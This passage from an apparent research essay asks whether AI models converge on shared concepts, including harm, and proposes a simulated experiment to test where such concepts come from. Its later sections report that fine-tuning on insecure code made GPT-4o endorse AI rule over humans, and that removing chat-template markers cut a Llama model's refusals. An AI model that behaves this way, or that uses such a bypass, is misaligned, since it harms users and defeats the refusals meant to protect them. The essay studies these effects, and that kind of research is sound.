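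But the tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. On one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, which Shi and colleagues traced to picking the best pair of layers. When they fixed the layers in advance, the correlation stayed positive. They regard global convergence as an open question.

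Koepke and colleagues argue that a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbours because the collection is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million pictures, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on these larger collections.

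The score remained stable when *k* grew with the collection so that the neighbours were always the closest 1%. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer scale of the test. Koepke and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that image and text models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

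Coarse agreement helps the vault's owner somewhat, because "diamond" and "empty pedestal" are coarse categories. However, the hard cases depend on details. Any representation of how things look will place a diamond close to a good fake, and a thief close to a courier with the same box.

Researchers also disagree about whether better models are still becoming more alike. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the trend of similarity rising with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. Across 21 language models, ability and similarity to a vision model had a correlation of 0.46 with Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. The correlation was 0.66 with careful descriptions written for the purpose, and still 0.59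 after those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Ability at arithmetic problems showed no significant correlation with similarity, which would make sense if the models share knowledge of the world rather than general skill.

With good captions, separately trained image and text models score above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which was built to match images with text. Two models of the same kind score about 0.5. None of these studies disputes that the models share something, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, warning that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation.

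### Finding the translation

If two models organise the world alike, we should be able to match their representations without being told which picture goes with which caption. This would greatly help with ontology identification, because the vault's owner could match the predictor's concepts to human ones without labels.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five data sets covering everyday photographs, environmental sounds, chest X-rays and three-dimensional medical scans. It worked only on the everyday photographs, from COCO. To match two models, a method has to find the part of each representation that varies with the other, then rotate one part to fit the other. The shared part was hardest to find in the medical data because it accounted for the smallest fraction of the variation there.

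With a modest number of matched examples, the method solved much of the problem. On one set of chest X-rays, it scored 0.862, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, using about 5% as many image–text pairs as comparable models had used. The owner of the vault also has matched examples, from the easy cases where anyone can see whether the diamond is there, but the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in those cases.

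### How models and people sort objects

Models can represent objects in similar ways to each other without representing them as people do. Researchers usually compare a model's object concepts with people's using the odd-one-out task, in which a participant decides which two of three objects are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who groups the suit with the car is probably thinking of manufactured things, while someone who groups it with the flamingo might be thinking of elegance.

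The largest human data set, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. That is a small sample of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects, so researchers fit a statistical model that scores each object on a few dozen dimensions and predicts people's choices from those scores.

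Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to AI models, collected 4.7 million judgements from them and reduced these to 66 dimensions. The dimensions correlate strongly with activity in regions of the human brain that respond to particular categories of thing, according to a summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). Models that process images as well as text made choices more like people's.

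This is good evidence that large models sort everyday objects roughly as we do. But the task tests kinds of things, as does the comparison of word meanings across languages, so a model could do well at it and still lose track of which diamond was on the pedestal a minute ago.

The simplest form of the inference from objects also predicts that models should match people best on concrete, physical features and worst on abstract ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found nearly the reverse when they compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered features such as emotion, how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The match was closest for features unrelated to the senses or movement, weaker for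 the senses and weakest for movement, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work.

So a model that has only read about roses matches our feelings about them better than our experience of their smell. This is a problem for any simple ranking that puts objects first. It does not contradict the case for objects, because that case is about where a thing is and how it moves, while the ratings are about how a human body encounters it. We would expect much the same result from Harwood's camera without colour.

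The gap can narrow. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's closer match with human ratings to the images in its training, and the improvement extended to ratings of touch. GPT-4 also differs from the text-only GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions later work in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' sensory ratings.

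How well models match people on abstract concepts depends on the test. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept in their own words. People describe abstract nouns partly through bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The 21 language models tested gave descriptions that differed greatly and consistently from people's. But the study also found features related to these kinds of experience inside one family of models. The models therefore seem to represent more of the human concept than they use when they describe it, so comparing answers alone could understate the match for concepts such as intention and harm.

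### Harmful requests and refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so what looks like a representation of harm inside such a model might only represent whether the model is about to refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a way to tell a model's representation of harmfulness apart from its representation of refusal. In a chat model's input, a few fixed markers after the user's instruction show that it has ended. At the last word of the instruction, the model's internal activity clusters by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the markers, it clusters by whether the model will refuse, which does not always match whether the request is harmful. Removing the markers lowered one Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

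The study also pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then in the direction that separates refusals from other replies. In a task designed to tell the two directions apart, the pushes had opposite effects on the model's answers. The model's behaviour therefore depends on this information.

Harmful requests are a narrower category than harm, though. Most examples in such studies are requests that nearly everyone would recognise as dangerous, such as asking for instructions to make a weapon. Recognising them does not require a baseline or an estimate of who would have been worse off. A model could separate these requests perfectly from harmless ones and still have no variable for the patients whom drug B harms.

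Probes for harmful requests may be narrower still. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that such probes did poorly on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, simple methods that only counted short sequences of words did about as well as the probes, and controlled tests suggested that the probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. This is the same problem as in the vault case. The probes' failure makes a high score on familiar examples poor evidence that the models have a better concept of harm, but it does not show that they lack one.

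### When bad conduct spreads

Further evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of giving users code with security flaws without warning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were plainly bad, such as dangerous advice or praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

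In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This time the bad conduct did not spread. The spread in the first experiment therefore depended on what the code implied about someone who would hand it over without a warning, rather than on a habit of writing flawed code.

Some researchers take this as a sign that the model has a general variable for good and bad conduct. If shifting that variable is the easiest way for training to fit the flawed code, everything else that depends on it shifts too. Later experiments are consistent with this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. In a companion study, they took a direction from the internal activity of one resulting model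 and used it to suppress bad answers in others trained on different data. They also found it hard to teach a model to give bad medical advice without making it behave badly on other subjects, and managed it only by penalising changes in its answers on those subjects.

But their models all started from the same language model, so the common direction may be peculiar to that model and is not an example of separate learners arriving at the same concept. The effect also occurs in several model families, which is better evidence for convergence, although those families all learned from much the same text.

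The variable may instead represent a type of person. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examined GPT-4o before and after similar training. The internal feature that best controlled the effect was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. On this account, the training makes the model imitate that type of person. In stories and news reports, people who sabotage others' work often also lie and threaten, so a model that has learned this association will extend one kind of bad conduct to the others.

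One of Betley and colleagues' experiments suggests how much a model's representation of bad conduct depends on human culture. They trained a model to continue lists of numbers, using examples whose continuations often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model then gave bad answers to other questions too, but only when their format resembled the training examples. The number 666 injures no one, so a learner can connect it with bad conduct only by learning from people who already do.

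### The world or the writing?

Large models could thus share a concept of harm simply because they have all read what people write about it. The same explanation covers much of the convergence between image and text models. People photograph things that interest them, frame the pictures to show those things clearly, and write mostly about the same things. A vision model and a language model that both learn about cars are learning from two records of human life with cars, so it would be surprising if their representations had nothing in common. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that meaning has a similar structure across languages, images and sounds, but rejects the Platonic explanation for it.

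More varied data would help only partly. Satellite images and medical scans show parts of the world that ordinary photographs do not, but people still built the instruments and decided where to point them. Complex categories also probably depend more on the training data than simple features do. Many vision networks learn to detect edges, which for mathematical reasons are an efficient way to encode almost any natural image. No comparable argument exists for complex categories.

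Models of molecules and materials allow a partial check, since many learn from simulated atoms rather than descriptions of daily life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 scientific models. Some take a molecule as a string of symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds of model were more alike than those of any reported pair of vision and language models, and the better a model predicted energies, the closer its representations were to those of the best model.

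This is encouraging for physical concepts, and human writing cannot explain most of it. Shared training data still had a large influence. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, models with the same training data grouped together before models with the same design. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. This made them more alike by some global measures, but only because they all failed to draw distinctions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of a natural abstraction unless the models also predict well.

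There is no similar evidence for harm. Networks trained without any human writing, such as DINOv2 and V-JEPA, show signs of representing objects, but researchers have reported representations of harm only in models trained on human text. These representations are weak evidence that harm is a natural abstraction, because people write about harm so much that a language model would probably represent it either way. Suppose you give even odds to the claim that harm is a natural abstraction, and you think a language model would represent harm with 95% probability if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Finding the representation should then raise your estimate from 50% to about 51%.

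If the world does force capable learners to form a concept of harm, then people have that concept, and models will find it both in the world and in our writing. Critics therefore cannot refute the hypothesis just by showing that models could have learned the concept from text, since models might also have been able to learn it without text.

Defenders can also reply that the source of a system's knowledge hardly matters in practice, since future systems will probably learn from human data too, and an owner who wants a system to know what harm is has little reason to care how it learned. This is a strong reply for systems much like today's language models, but it replaces a claim about all capable minds with one about how companies currently train their models, which they can change. A system may begin with human writing and then learn for a long time from simulations or trial and error, where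 nothing rewards it for keeping human boundaries. The vault's predictor learns from camera footage and may never learn from text. Human writing is also least informative about situations that no person has met or understood, which are where the owner most needs a reliable answer. And as with the anthropologist who studies food taboos, a system can learn what people call harmful without using the concept to plan.

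### A test that could separate the explanations

To find out whether a model gets the concept from the world or from the writing, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Removing all discussion of harm from a language model's training text would be a poor way to do this, because the remaining text would still be full of apologies, warnings and lawsuits, which reflect people's concept of harm.

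The simulated drug trial is a better starting point. Researchers could give several groups of networks the same simulated patients and vary only the commentary. One group would learn from the medical records alone. A second would also read reports by simulated doctors who call a patient harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without treatment. The doctors in the third group's reports would compare each patient with someone who received standard care. The two explanations then make different predictions:

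| What the networks learn from | If the world supplies the concept | If the writing supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Networks of different designs develop the same variable for harm | No clear variable, or different ones in different networks |
| Records and reports that compare with no treatment | The same variable again | A variable for harm compared with no treatment |
| Records and reports that compare with standard care | The same variable again | A variable for harm compared with standard care |

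The result could well be mixed. All the groups might represent how each patient would have fared under each treatment, while only the reports determined which comparison a network treated as harm. That would support the view that the general form of harm is natural but people choose the baseline.

The test would need controls. A variable for something physical, such as the amount of drug in a patient's blood, should appear in all three groups. If it doesn't, the networks are too weak for the test to be informative. If the probe finds an arbitrary category in any group, such as patients whose record number is divisible by seven, it is finding concepts that the networks do not use. As with DINOv2, the researchers should also remove the supposed variable and check that predictions get worse.

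Networks that learn from actions and their effects would be especially suitable, since harm depends on what a different action would have led to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question of convergence to such models and describes the area as largely unexplored. However, whoever writes the simulation must decide what counts as a patient and what makes a patient better or worse off, which could build a human concept of harm into the simulated world. To reduce this risk, several teams could write their simulations independently, or the simulated creatures could have only bodies that can fail and behaviour that tends to keep them working. If networks trained in such different worlds still developed matching variables for harm, human writing could not be the reason.
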